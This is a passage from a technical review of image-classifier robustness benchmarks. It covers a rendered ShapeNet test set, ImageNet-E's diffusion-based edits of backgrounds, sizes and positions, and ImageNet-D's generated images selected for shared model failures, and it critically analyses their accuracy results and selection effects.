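*Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset* (Leinberger, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Bamberg, takes a more direct approach and first scores each vision model on an unaltered render. The thesis uses three objects from each of 55 categories in ShapeNet, a free library of 3D models. These correspond to about 70 ImageNet classes, all man-made objects.

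Leinberger rendered each object 21 times in Unreal Engine 5. One image is the control, which shows the object from the front in its original material, on a plain background and in natural light. Each of the other 20 differs from the control in one way. Four change the viewpoint, five the material, five the background and five the lighting, and one adds fog. The scores cover 160 objects, or 3,360 images.

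Most of the models classified each test image by nearest neighbours, using the labels of the ImageNet photographs whose features were closest to its own. The larger DINOv2 model, which Meta trained on images without labels or captions, scored 81.1% on ImageNet and 38.6% on the renders. CLIP-L scored higher on ImageNet (87.5%) but lower on the renders (34.4%). ResNet-50 scored 77.5% on ImageNet and 9.2% on the renders.

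The CLIP result is for a version fine-tuned on ImageNet; without fine-tuning, CLIP-L reached 17.4% on the renders. Neither version used CLIP's text network, so the scores can't be compared with the zero-shot results on PUG: ImageNet and are weak evidence of how CLIP performs in normal use.

Accuracy on selected settings, in per cent (DINOv3-L is DINOv2's successor, and ResNet-50 here uses its own classifier instead of nearest neighbours):

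| Setting | DINOv2-L | DINOv3-L | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 43.8 | 44.4 | 18.8 |
| Seen from behind | 28.1 | 31.3 | 11.3 |
| Seen from above | 18.1 | 21.9 | 1.9 |
| Wood | 41.9 | 41.3 | 6.3 |
| Camouflage | 34.4 | 27.5 | 3.1 |
| Glass | 22.5 | 21.3 | 3.1 |
| Living room | 38.8 | 37.5 | 7.5 |
| Red light | 45.0 | 41.3 | 10.0 |
| Dim light | 48.1 | 45.0 | 21.3 |
| Fog | 45.6 | 48.8 | 19.4 |

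In the control row, before any factor has changed, DINOv2-L is already 37 points below its ImageNet accuracy of 81.1%. The worst change, the view from above, lowers accuracy by another 26 points. So a low overall score on a rendered set mostly reflects something other than the factors it is meant to test. Possible causes include the rendered look and crude 3D models. These 70 classes may also be harder than average, since the 81.1% covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

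Labeling is another problem, because a person has to decide which ImageNet class each 3D model belongs to. In Leinberger's list, 11 objects, including the sofas and skateboards, have the index 000, which apparently means they have no ImageNet class. Any prediction for them seems to count as an error. Leaving them out would raise DINOv2-L's control score from 43.8% to about 47%. Three drink cans are labeled "pop bottle".

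Subtracting the control removes most of these problems, because the object, its label and the graphics are the same in both images. It works less well for weak models, which have few correct answers to lose. Showing objects from above lowers DINOv2-L's accuracy by 26 points and ResNet-50's by only 17, but DINOv2-L loses 59% of its correct answers and ResNet-50 loses 90%. Leinberger points out that a chair, a table and a dishwasher look almost the same from above. People would therefore probably make some of these errors too, even though the label is correct.

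The thesis also helps to interpret PUG: ImageNet's light scores. Coloured light did not lower DINOv2-L's score on Leinberger's images, which was between 45.0% and 47.5%. The smaller DINOv2-B scored 6.1% on PUG's light images. The lights and model sizes differ, but a gap this large suggests that the Opera scene causes much of PUG's low score.

Leinberger made a second set of the same objects in plastic of nine colours. DINOv2-L's score varies little with colour, from 29.7% to 31.8%, compared with 48.1% for the original materials. Leinberger attributes the 17-point drop to the loss of surface texture, but viewpoint may explain most of it. The plastic scores average over five viewpoints, including the view from above. For front views alone, Leinberger reports 45.2% on the plastic set, slightly more than the 43.8% for original materials in the main set.

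There is also some evidence that results on rendered images carry over to photographs. Leinberger ranked 28 model configurations on each of 15 test sets. The ranking on the main rendered set had a correlation of 0.83 with the ranking on ObjectNet and 0.84 with ImageNet-A, both of which consist of real photographs, but only 0.60 with ImageNet. Many of the configurations are variants of the same few models, so the effective sample is smaller than 28. Still, the correlation with ObjectNet would probably be lower if the rendered set measured only tolerance for game graphics.

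On PUG: ImageNet, the best configuration in the same comparison, DINOv3-L, reached 56.6%, so the set was far from saturated for these models in 2026. A single score over the whole set mainly measures how well a model handles different backgrounds, because 64 of each object's 122 images vary the background.

### The limits of 3D assets

Both sets cover only a small part of ImageNet. More than a hundred of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, and neither set contains a dog. A 3D model of a dog would have to show what distinguishes its breed from others. PUG: ImageNet labels some objects "cat" or "frog", although ImageNet divides both into several classes. ResNet-101 scored 16% on the cats and 5% on the frogs, and these low scores may be partly due to how the set's labels were matched to ImageNet's.

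Good 3D models also take a lot of time or money to find. Bordes and colleagues spent a year collecting data for the PUG sets, and they warn that the quality of the Sketchfab assets varies significantly. They did not filter out images in which something hides the object. Leinberger chose ShapeNet because better models would have been too expensive or taken too long to find.

With only three to five objects per class, one bad 3D model can distort a class's score. Averaged over all the models tested, Leinberger's pianos were placed in the right broad category 70% of the time and the buses 2% of the time. Leinberger attributes this to buses depending more on texture and context. Three unconvincing buses would produce the same result, and only a test with human viewers could distinguish between the two explanations.

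Weather is difficult for a different reason. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) say that rendered test sets are realistic and allow smooth control over the strength of a change, but that snow is very hard to model this way. Snow has to settle on each object according to its shape, whereas a change of light applies to the whole scene. Bordes and colleagues left weather for future work. Leinberger included fog, but only at one density, and it slightly improved the scores of all three models in the table. For DINOv2-L, the gain of 1.9 points amounts to three more objects out of 160. Leinberger attributes the gains to light fog hiding the background while leaving the object visible. Denser fog might well have the opposite effect.

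## ImageNet-E: changing the background, size and position of a photographed object

Rendered test sets contain few animals. *ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023, a different team from LAION-C's) avoids this limitation by editing photographs; the E stands for editing. Its program separates the animal in an ImageNet picture from its surroundings, then changes the background or shrinks, moves or rotates the animal. Because the animal still comes from the original photograph, the label remains reliable unless the animal becomes too small to identify.

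### How the editing works

An earlier test set, ImageNet-9, also swaps backgrounds, but it cuts along rectangular boxes and pastes the pieces together. This leaves visible edges, and a model that gets such a picture wrong may be reacting to the edges. Li and colleagues use a diffusion model to hide the join. They need a photograph and a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. To shrink an animal, the program

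1. removes the animal and fills the hole with an inpainting network, which leaves a picture of the background alone;
2. shrinks the cut-out animal and its mask;
3. adds a moderate amount of noise to the background picture;
4. uses the diffusion model to remove a little of the noise;
5. adds a matching amount of noise to the shrunken animal and copies it into the picture;
6. repeats steps 4 and 5, 25 times in all, until no noise is left.

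Step 5 combines the two pictures pixel by pixel:

new picture = M · (noisy animal) + (1 − M) · (partly cleaned background)

where the mask M is 1 on the animal and 0 elsewhere. Because the program copies the animal in at every noise level, the model can adjust the surroundings to it as it goes. The last copy is almost free of noise, so the animal in the finished picture is nearly identical to the photographed one, apart from its size. Li and colleagues measured an FID of 32.59 for pictures resized this way and 50.64 for plain pasting.

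Moving or rotating the animal changes only step 2. The program shifts the cut-out by a random distance that keeps it inside the frame, or turns it by a random angle. The rotation stays in the plane of the image, so it can't show the animal from behind or from above, whereas a renderer could.

### Making a background busier or simpler

For background edits, the program starts from the original photograph, adds more noise than before (50 steps' worth) and steers the model while it cleans the picture. The steering needs a number that measures how busy the picture is. Li and colleagues use

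L = Σ |F(x)|

where F is the Fourier transform, which rewrites picture x as a sum of wave patterns ranging from broad gradients to fine stripes. |F(x)| is the amplitude, or strength, of each pattern, and the sum runs over all of them.

For a row of four grey pixels with brightness 0.5, L is 2. If the pixels alternate between 0.75 and 0.25, L is 3, and if they alternate between 1 and 0, L is 4. The average brightness is the same in all three rows. L therefore rises with contrast as well as the amount of detail, so part of what makes a background "busier" may be stronger contrast.

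At each step the program has only a noisy picture xₜ, so it first estimates the clean one from the model's noise prediction ε:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − āₜ) · ε) / √āₜ

Here āₜ falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise increases. The program then finds the small change to the pixels of x̂₀ that would raise L fastest, and shifts the next step by λ times that change. Setting λ to 20 raises L and makes the background busier, while setting it to −20 lowers L and makes the background simpler. An adversarially guided variant replaces L with a classifier's loss on the correct label, so the background changes in ways that make that classifier more likely to fail.

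Li and colleagues first tried counting only the fine patterns, but this mostly produced noise. They also checked example pictures with the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, a standard measure of texture that counts how often pairs of brightness values occur next to each other. Its results matched those of L on which backgrounds were more complex.

### What the set contains

ImageNet-E starts from 4,352 photographs in 373 classes, nearly all of them animals. The masks come from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with hand-annotated outlines. Li and colleagues chose animals because their natural backgrounds are less cluttered, and because the diffusion model drew people badly. Each photograph appears in 11 versions, for a total of 47,872 images:

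- five backgrounds: simpler, busier, adversarially guided, taken at random from another ImageNet picture, and a reconstruction control with λ = 0;
- four sizes: as large as the frame allows, or 10%, 8% or 5% of the picture's area;
- one random position;
- one random rotation.

At 5% of a 224 × 224 picture, the animal covers about 2,500 pixels, roughly a 50 × 50 square. Li and colleagues write that they can still recognise such an object, but they support this with an example, not a test with human viewers. Viewers can easily recognise a dog at that size, but they may have trouble naming its breed, which many ImageNet labels require.

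### How much accuracy models lose

Li and colleagues report the drop in top-1 accuracy from the original photographs to the edited ones. Their two headline figures are averages over seven models: 9.23 points for busier backgrounds and 18.34 points when the object fills 5% of the picture. A selection of the drops, in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy before editing (%) | Simpler background | Busier background | Random background | 5% size | 5% size, random position | Random rotation |
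|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven | 94.2 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 18.3 | 22.6 | 18.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.7 | 7.3 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 21.3 | 26.5 | 25.1 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 82.0 | 4.8 | 13.6 | 15.3 | 25.5 | 32.5 | 32.0 |
| ResNet-50, stylized training | 91.6 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 13.6 | 24.2 | 29.2 | 27.2 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.6 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 21.1 | 19.6 |
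| ConvNeXt-B | 96.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| ViT-B | 95.4 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 11.0 | 14.5 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 80.0 | 11.6 | 15.3 | 20.1 | 25.3 | 28.9 | 21.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 93.7 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 18.2 | 23.3 | 28.6 | 22.0 |

ResNet-50 loses 15.7 points on average over the ten edits, and ConvNeXt-B, a larger and newer convolutional network, loses 7.3. In most model families, the larger version loses less than the smaller one.

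Simpler backgrounds also lower accuracy, by 6.2 points on average, although Li and colleagues expected them to make objects easier to spot. This suggests that much of the 9.23-point drop with busier backgrounds comes from changing the background at all, which can remove helpful context such as water behind a fish. The 3-point difference between the two drops is probably a better estimate of how much busyness matters.

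The random-position figures also include the effect of size, because Li and colleagues move only objects they have already shrunk to 5%. Shrinking accounts for 18.3 of the 22.6 points lost on average, and moving accounts for about 4.

If the program shrinks an animal from 40% of the photograph to 5%, it has to invent the background for the other 35%. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that ImageNet-E's diffusion model struggles to recover the background because it works without a text description of the scene. The reconstruction control, which lowers the seven models' accuracy by 1.3 points on average, can't measure this problem because it leaves no hole to fill. Enlarging the animal as far as the frame allows lowers accuracy by only 2.2 points, so the blending itself seems fairly harmless. It is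 unclear how much a badly filled hole lowers accuracy.

### Robust training and CLIP

Adversarial training exposes a model to small worst-case changes in its input. Stylized training repaints the training pictures in other styles so that the model relies less on texture. Both did worse on average than ordinary training, with drops of 19.0 points for adversarial training and 17.0 for stylized training, compared with 15.7 for the ordinarily trained ResNet-50.

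The result for stylized training is the more convincing of the two, because that model starts within about a point of the ordinary ResNet-50. It also beats the ordinary model on ImageNet-C, with an mCE of 69.3 against 76.7. Its largest extra losses are on adversarially guided backgrounds and small objects, but it does slightly better on busier backgrounds. Li and colleagues suspect that the model relies too much on shape. For example, it mistook a small sea urchin for an acorn, even though the texture was clearly that of a sea urchin.

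The adversarially trained model starts 11 points lower in accuracy, which makes the drops hard to compare. The ordinary ResNet-50 gives 12.7 right answers for every wrong one on the original photographs and 2.5 at 5% size, about a fifth as many. The adversarially trained model goes from 4.5 to 1.3, a smaller proportional fall, so it is more robust by this measure even though it loses more points. The result is clearer in an extra experiment with leopard-print backgrounds, where the ordinary model fell to 57.2% accuracy and the adversarially trained one fell to 25.1%, a larger fall by either measure.

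The same problem affects zero-shot CLIP. At 5% size it loses 25.3 points and ViT-B only 14.5, but ViT-B's ratio of right to wrong answers falls proportionally more, from 20.6 to 4.2, compared with 4.0 to 1.2 for CLIP. Effective robustness would be the natural way to settle this, but Li and colleagues don't fit the baseline it requires. The fine-tuned CLIP is easier to judge because it has the same type of network as ViT-B and starts less than two points behind, yet it loses 23.3 points. So CLIP's web-scale training brought no visible advantage here, although it did well on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

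Extra data may still help. A larger fine-tuned CLIP loses 8.5 points on average. EfficientNet-L2, a very large network trained partly on extra images that an earlier model had labelled, loses only 4.9.

### Whether the edited images stay close to ImageNet

Li and colleagues describe ImageNet-E as in-distribution, meaning that its pictures still look like ImageNet photographs. They contrast it with ObjectNet, where a model may fail because the photographs differ from ImageNet's in ways that weren't controlled. The in-distribution label applies to the properties that the edits were meant to leave unchanged. Under a stricter definition, many of the images are out-of-distribution in at least one respect, since few ImageNet photographs show an animal filling only 5% of the frame.

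ImageNet-E's main figure is an FID from ImageNet of 15.57, compared with 34.99 for ImageNet-9. However, the 15.57 is for the random-background version, which is close to a best case because it combines real animals with backgrounds from real ImageNet photographs. The version with resized objects has an FID of 32.59, nearly as high as ImageNet-9's, and shrinking an object to 5% of the picture lowers models' accuracy more than a random background does.

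The ImageNet-E paper also tested two out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, Energy and GradNorm, which use a classifier's outputs and gradients to score how familiar a picture is. ImageNet-E's scores overlapped with ImageNet's far more than the other test sets' scores did. The detectors thus detected little unusual in ImageNet-E's pictures, even though classifiers fail on them much more often than on ImageNet's. This may mean that the pictures are realistic, or that the detectors are insensitive to this kind of change.

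The best evidence comes from a third check. Many networks rescale their internal signals using averages recorded during training. Noise and blur shift these averages, so recomputing them on the test images usually raises accuracy under such corruptions. On ImageNet-E, recomputing them hardly changed ResNet-50's accuracy, which went from 79.34% to 79.33% on busier backgrounds and from 65.21% to 65.14% on random positions. The editing therefore probably doesn't add a uniform haze or grain. The check can't rule out a faint seam around the animal, because a seam would barely affect an average over the whole picture.

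### Using the results to repair a model

ResNet-50 was weak on changed backgrounds, so Li and colleagues trained one while randomly swapping the backgrounds of its training images. ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.0%, even though only 8,781 training images, about 0.7% of the total, had masks. Accuracy also rose from 6.5% to 9.4% on ImageNet-A and from 27.5% to 29.4% on ImageNet-Sketch, and mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell from 68.6 to 65.8.

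The gain on ImageNet-E was 1.3 points, slightly less than on ordinary ImageNet. The model seems to have improved in general, since training that mainly fixed a weakness with backgrounds would be expected to produce a larger gain on the test that changes them. However, ImageNet-E's average also includes changes to size, position and rotation, and Li and colleagues call the experiment a toy example.

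In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on all of ImageNet. They used software to find the object in each training picture, then placed the objects on other backgrounds at new sizes and positions throughout training. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 78.3% to 78.8%, averaged over three runs. Since masks for nearly every image added only half a point, it is doubtful that masks for 0.7% of them explain a gain of 1.5 points, though the two teams' training recipes differ. ViT-B gained 3.5 points with the recipe used for ResNet-50, up to 6.0 with a weaker one, and nothing with the strongest.

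Nauen and colleagues also used their method to measure the effect of position more directly. They divided the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and placed a shrunken object in each cell. ResNet-50's accuracy was on average 24% lower in the eight outer cells than in the centre, and training with their method reduced the gap to 16%. In ImageNet-E, ResNet-50 loses only about 7% of its accuracy when a small object is moved (71.4% to 66.2%). But the object may already be off-centre in the original photograph, and its new random position may be near the middle, so ImageNet-E probably understates how much models depend on a central object.

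### Later results

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) tested 16 models on ImageNet-E in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*. They focused mainly on state space models, which read an image patch by patch while updating a running summary and need less computation than transformers on large images. VMamba-B, the largest state space model they tested without transformer layers, scored 91.3% on busier backgrounds and 86.0% at 5% size. ConvNeXt-B had the highest scores of the 16 on both, with 91.5% and 86.7%.

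Their ResNet-50 scored 86.8% on busier backgrounds, compared with 79.3% in the original paper. The edit was the same, but the model was probably trained differently, since nearly all of its scores are within half a point of those that Li and colleagues list for a ResNet-50 with modern training. Anyone comparing a new method with "ResNet-50" on ImageNet-E should check how that ResNet-50 was trained, because the training recipe alone changes the score by about 8 points here.

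The 9.23-point figure depends on the source photographs and the models as well as the edit. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) applied the same background editing to 1,000 other ImageNet photographs. Busier backgrounds lowered the average accuracy of seven models by only 2.5 points, and adversarially guided ones by 7.5. Malik and colleagues had picked photographs that models classify reliably and in which the object stands out clearly, so the background could change more before models made errors.

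Malik and colleagues' own method finds the object automatically and uses Stable Diffusion to draw a new background from a text prompt. They argue that the Fourier objective gives too little control, since it can make a background busier but can't make it red, for example. The hardest of their colour prompts lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, and the hardest of their texture prompts by 16.2. Text prompts can also make images easier to classify. When the prompt was "a picture of a" plus the class name, CLIP's accuracy was 4.2 points higher than on the original photographs. Malik and colleagues suggest that this is because the generator uses CLIP's own text encoder. The generator may also have drawn hints of the class into the background. ImageNet-E avoids this problem because its edits use no text.

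Yin and colleagues used masks to change the size and position of objects in tests of semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. They filled the background with a text-guided model to avoid the weakness they see in ImageNet-E. Models that accept any class name as text and were trained on massive datasets were no more robust to these changes than models with a fixed list of classes. This agrees with the CLIP results on ImageNet-E.

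### Masks, classes and models

ImageNet-E is small mainly because it needs masks, which are less of an obstacle now than they were in 2023. On average, 91% of the area of Nauen and colleagues' automatic masks lies inside the boxes that people drew around the objects. But automatic masks still need filtering. Malik and colleagues started with 30,000 photographs for *ObjectCompose* and kept 5,505 after removing those with unclear object boundaries or poor masks.

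The narrow choice of classes seems to have only a limited effect on the results. Li and colleagues repeated two of the edits on 10,919 photographs from 919 classes, including manufactured objects. The average drops were somewhat larger, at 12.2 points for backgrounds and 22.2 points for 5% size, and larger models again did better.

The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The original results cover classifiers available by early 2023, and the best of them, EfficientNet-L2, lost only 4.1 points on busier backgrounds and 5.0 at 5% size. It still classified 93.6% and 92.6% of those edited images correctly, which leaves little room for ImageNet-E to separate stronger models.

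## ImageNet-D: generated objects in unusual settings, selected for difficulty

ImageNet-E can change an animal's surroundings, but the animal always comes from a photograph. Zhang and colleagues generate the whole picture from text, so they can put a bench in a swimming pool or make a backpack out of an unlikely material. Models do very badly on the resulting test set, ImageNet-D. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet photographs, falls from 72.1% on ImageNet to 12.0% on ImageNet-D, which is the paper's headline 60-point drop. But Zhang and colleagues kept only images that several known models had already misclassified, which lowers scores whatever the images show.

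### How the set is made

The test uses the 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet. The settings come from Broden, an image collection with labels for scenes, textures and materials. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew every class with every setting, one unusual property at a time:

| Property | Number of values | Example prompt | Pairs with the 113 classes | Images in the finished set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
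| Background | 468 | A backpack in the wheat field | 52,884 | 3,764 |
| Texture | 47 | A knitted backpack | 5,311 | 498 |
| Material | 32 | A backpack made of leather | 3,616 | 573 |

Zhang and colleagues then ran four surrogate models on the images and kept only those that all four misclassified. Three of the surrogates are versions of CLIP (ViT-L/14, the same network with larger input images, and a ResNet-50). The fourth is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Finally, people removed images that didn't clearly show the right object, leaving 4,835 images.

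The paper doesn't give the size of the original pool, but one of its later experiments uses 111,098 generated images that the surrogates classified correctly. The final set is therefore probably less than 5% of what Stable Diffusion produced.

The human check matters more here than in a test set without selection, because the selection step keeps images the generator got wrong as well as those that are hard to classify. Suppose that 2% of a pool of 10,000 images don't show the class in their label, and that all four surrogates predict a class other than the label on 90% of these and on 1% of the rest. The selection would then keep 180 mislabeled images and 98 correctly labeled ones, so nearly two thirds of the "hard" images would have the wrong label.

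Graduate students checked the images first, followed by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For each image, Zhang and colleagues told the workers the class name and asked whether they could recognise that object in the image and whether the object shown could be used as one. Ten workers judged each image. Every batch of up to 20 images contained hidden tests: one image that clearly matched its class name, one that clearly didn't, and two that appeared twice. Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who failed a test. In total, 679 workers completed 1,540 batches, with 91.09% agreement on a sample of ImageNet-D's images.

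That figure is high enough to rule out bad labels as the main reason for scores near 10%. Even if every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect classifier would still score about 91%. But the figure doesn't measure human accuracy. The workers knew which object to look for and had read a warning that its background or material might be strange, which made the task much easier than identifying the object unaided.

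The two questions also don't cover whether another class is visible. In one of the paper's examples, CLIP labels a plunger on a badminton court "tennis racket". That label would be defensible if the generator had also drawn a racket. Zhang and colleagues wanted every image to show a single class, but only the students' round could have enforced this.

### Scores by type of model

Zhang and colleagues tested 25 models. A selection of their results, in per cent:

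| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Background | Texture | Material | ImageNet-D overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 62.8 | 27.2 | 9.8 | 11.5 | 12.4 | 10.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 67.7 | 32.3 | 12.4 | 13.7 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.1 | 34.8 | 10.5 | 16.9 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7 | 32.7 | 7.7 | 14.1 | 15.5 | 9.3 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.5 | 42.9 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 25.8 | 22.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.1 | 43.7 | 18.7 | 33.3 | 30.4 | 21.6 |
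| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 54.9 | 20.6 | 22.9 | 29.3 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 76.0 | 52.9 | 40.5 | 36.3 | 49.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 71.8 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 72.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.1 | 78.7 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 72.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (34B) | 85.8 | 77.5 | 68.8 | 46.7 | 54.1 | 64.8 |

The first four models are convolutional networks and vision transformers trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The last four are vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. They were tested on an easier version of the task, so their scores aren't comparable with those of the other models. The ImageNet scores are lower than usual (65.8% instead of 76.1% for a ResNet-50), presumably because they cover only the 113 shared classes.

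CLIP scores about twice as high as the ImageNet-trained networks, even though three of the four surrogates were CLIP models. Otherwise the scores are hard to interpret. CLIP ViT-B/16 is 12 points better than CLIP ResNet-101 on ObjectNet, but the two are level on ImageNet-D. ResNet-152 and Wide ResNet-50 both score about 69% on ImageNet, but 14.4% and 9.3% on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues report that models that do better on ImageNet also do better on ImageNet-D. This trend holds across all 25 models, but only loosely within each family.

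Among the network designs compared, Swin and ConvNeXt did better than ViT on unusual backgrounds but slightly worse on textures and materials. More training data helped more consistently. A ConvNeXt first trained on the larger ImageNet collection of about 22,000 classes beat the ordinary ConvNeXt on all three parts of the test set, most clearly on backgrounds.

Zhang and colleagues note that ImageNet-D is harder than ObjectNet, even though ObjectNet varies several properties at once and ImageNet-D varies one. The difference in difficulty is a poor guide to which shift is worse for models, because ImageNet-D's images were selected for difficulty, whereas Barbu and colleagues did not choose ObjectNet's photographs by running classifiers on them.

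### How much of the drop comes from selection

Before selecting any images, Zhang and colleagues ran CLIP ViT-L/14 on the full pool. It correctly classified 95.8% of the background images, 94.0% of the texture images and 93.8% of the material images. The same model scored 74.6% on ImageNet and 66.9% on ObjectNet. The generated objects in unusual settings were therefore easier for CLIP than ImageNet photographs, by about 20 percentage points of accuracy.

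The prompt names one object, and the generator usually makes it the subject of the picture. Photographs are more likely to show several objects. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier estimates that between 15% and 21% of ImageNet's evaluation images contain objects from several classes, though each image has only one official label.

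CLIP ViT-L/14 was then one of the surrogates, so it scores 0% on the finished set by construction. Selection alone lowers its accuracy by about 95 points, with no change to the images. Selection also lowers the accuracy of a target model, which took no part in it, but by less.

A made-up pool shows how large it can be. Suppose every model misclassifies 2% of the images in an easy group that makes up 95% of the pool, and 80% of the images in a hard group that makes up the other 5%. Within each group, the models' errors are independent. Any model then scores 94.1% on the pool. Now keep only the images that one surrogate gets wrong. These are 4% of the pool from the hard group (0.05 × 0.8) and 1.9% from the easy group (0.95 × 0.02), so 68% of the selected images are hard. A new model's expected accuracy on them is

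0.68 × 0.20 + 0.32 × 0.98 ≈ 0.45

It would be 21% with two surrogates and 20% with four. These figures are close to CLIP ViT-B/16's score on ImageNet-D. The example requires only that some images be harder than others for all models, without assuming anything about backgrounds or materials.

Zhang and colleagues ran the obvious comparison themselves. They applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs and called the result ImageNet (Failure). Accuracy in per cent:

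| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet (Failure) | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 11.1 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 41.4 | 49.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 65.2 | 72.0 |

They present this as support for using generated images, which expose shared failures about as well as photographs do and cost less to collect. But the table is also the best evidence against attributing CLIP's 46-point drop on ImageNet-D to unusual settings, because selecting for difficulty alone lowers its accuracy on unaltered photographs by 57 points.

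The comparison isn't perfectly fair to ImageNet-D. Kisel and colleagues, again citing earlier work, put the share of wrong labels in ImageNet's evaluation set at about 20%, and selecting for failures raises that share. Zhang and colleagues describe no human check of the selected photographs like the one they ran on ImageNet-D. With correct labels, CLIP would probably score higher than 11.1% on those photographs. But correcting the labels seems unlikely to restore most of the 57 points, because selection has a strong effect even in the made-up pool, where every label is right.

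Unusual settings may still lower accuracy somewhat, but the paper has no plain images from the same generator, such as a backpack with no special background, for comparison. If CLIP scored 99% on plain images, the settings would lower its accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The paper also reports accuracy on the unselected pool only for CLIP ViT-L/14. ImageNet-trained networks may be much less accurate on that pool, since Dünkel and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 correctly classifies only 68% of plain Stable Diffusion images in a random sample of 100 classes. The selection may therefore explain only part of the 50-to-60-point drops for these networks, and some of the rest could come from the generator rather than the settings.

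### The case that shared failures transfer

The images are selected using existing surrogate models because future models can't be tested yet. Zhang and colleagues call an image a shared failure if several surrogates get it wrong, and call shared failures transferable if unknown target models also have low accuracy on them. If failures transfer, four old models are enough to build a test that is hard for new ones.

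To check this, they built test sets from the shared failures of one to eight surrogates and tested the target models CLIP ViT-B/16, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 on each. Accuracy fell as they added surrogates, but the decline slowed after about four, so they used four for ImageNet-D. The same happened for backgrounds, textures and materials.

The low scores on ImageNet-D mean that something about these images is difficult for many models. If classifiers made their mistakes at random, selection would not affect a new model's score. In the made-up pool, if each model had the same 5.9% chance of misclassifying every image, a new model would still score 94.1% on images that four others had got wrong.

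It is less clear what causes these shared failures. Some look like confusion about the setting. For example, CLIP labels the bench in the swimming pool "swimming trunks". When Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to find the ImageNet photographs most similar to ImageNet-D images, it often returned ones with a similar background or an object that tends to go with that background, so the background seems to outweigh the object in CLIP's features for these images. However, these examples don't show how many failures come from the setting, and an oddly shaped or half-drawn object would also cause failures that models share.

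The target models are also less independent of the surrogates than the test suggests. CLIP ViT-B/16 was trained on the same 400 million images as the three CLIP surrogates. LLaVA uses one of those surrogates, CLIP ViT-L/14, as its image encoder. Its accuracy drops by 29.7 points, compared with 16.8 for MiniGPT-4, which uses a different encoder. But LLaVA-1.5 also uses a CLIP surrogate as its encoder and drops by only 17.1 points, so the encoder can't fully explain the difference.

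Research on language models gives more reason to worry about this. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 different models in turn to filter the easy examples out of four language test sets. Stronger filter models produced harder tests for everyone, much as Zhang and colleagues found with more surrogates. But three side effects appeared:

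- The filtered test was hardest for models that shared their pretraining with the filter model.
- The ranking of models changed with the choice of filter. On one test set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model, so a few examples could reorder them.
- The examples that remained were disproportionately ones whose labels annotators disagreed about.

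ImageNet-D's human check addresses the third problem but not the first two. The flat CLIP scores are consistent with the first problem. Among the CLIP models in the table, ViT-B/16 is the most similar to the ViT-L/14 surrogates, and it is also the one whose ObjectNet advantage disappears on ImageNet-D. The second problem may explain why the 14 convolutional networks, which score 57% to 69% on ImageNet, score 7% to 14% on ImageNet-D and rank in a rather different order. The language experiments used a somewhat different filtering method, so the parallel is only suggestive.

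Selection also narrows what the test covers. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) points out that filtering can remove examples that test skills the filter model already has, even when the task depends on those skills. ImageNet-D excludes any image that even one of the four surrogates recognised, so a new model could fail on many of the excluded images without lowering its score. Some classes also supply many more images than others, so the overall score depends heavily on the objects that are difficult for CLIP and ResNet-50.

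I think the fairest use of ImageNet-D is therefore as a collection of known hard cases.

### Vision-language models chose between two labels

LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 produce free text, which may not match any class name, so Zhang and colleagues asked them to identify the main object in each image from two options. These were the correct class and the wrong class in which CLIP ViT-L/14 had the most confidence. Random guessing scores 50% on this test but less than 1% when choosing among 113 classes, so MiniGPT-4's 72% is not directly comparable with CLIP ViT-B/16's 22%.

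A rough correction for guessing assumes that a model answers correctly without guessing on a share k of the images and picks at random between two options on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1. MiniGPT-4's 88.8% on ImageNet corresponds to k = 78%, and its 72.0% on ImageNet-D to k = 44%, which doubles the drop from 17 points to 34. LLaVA's 49.7% corresponds to a k of about zero.

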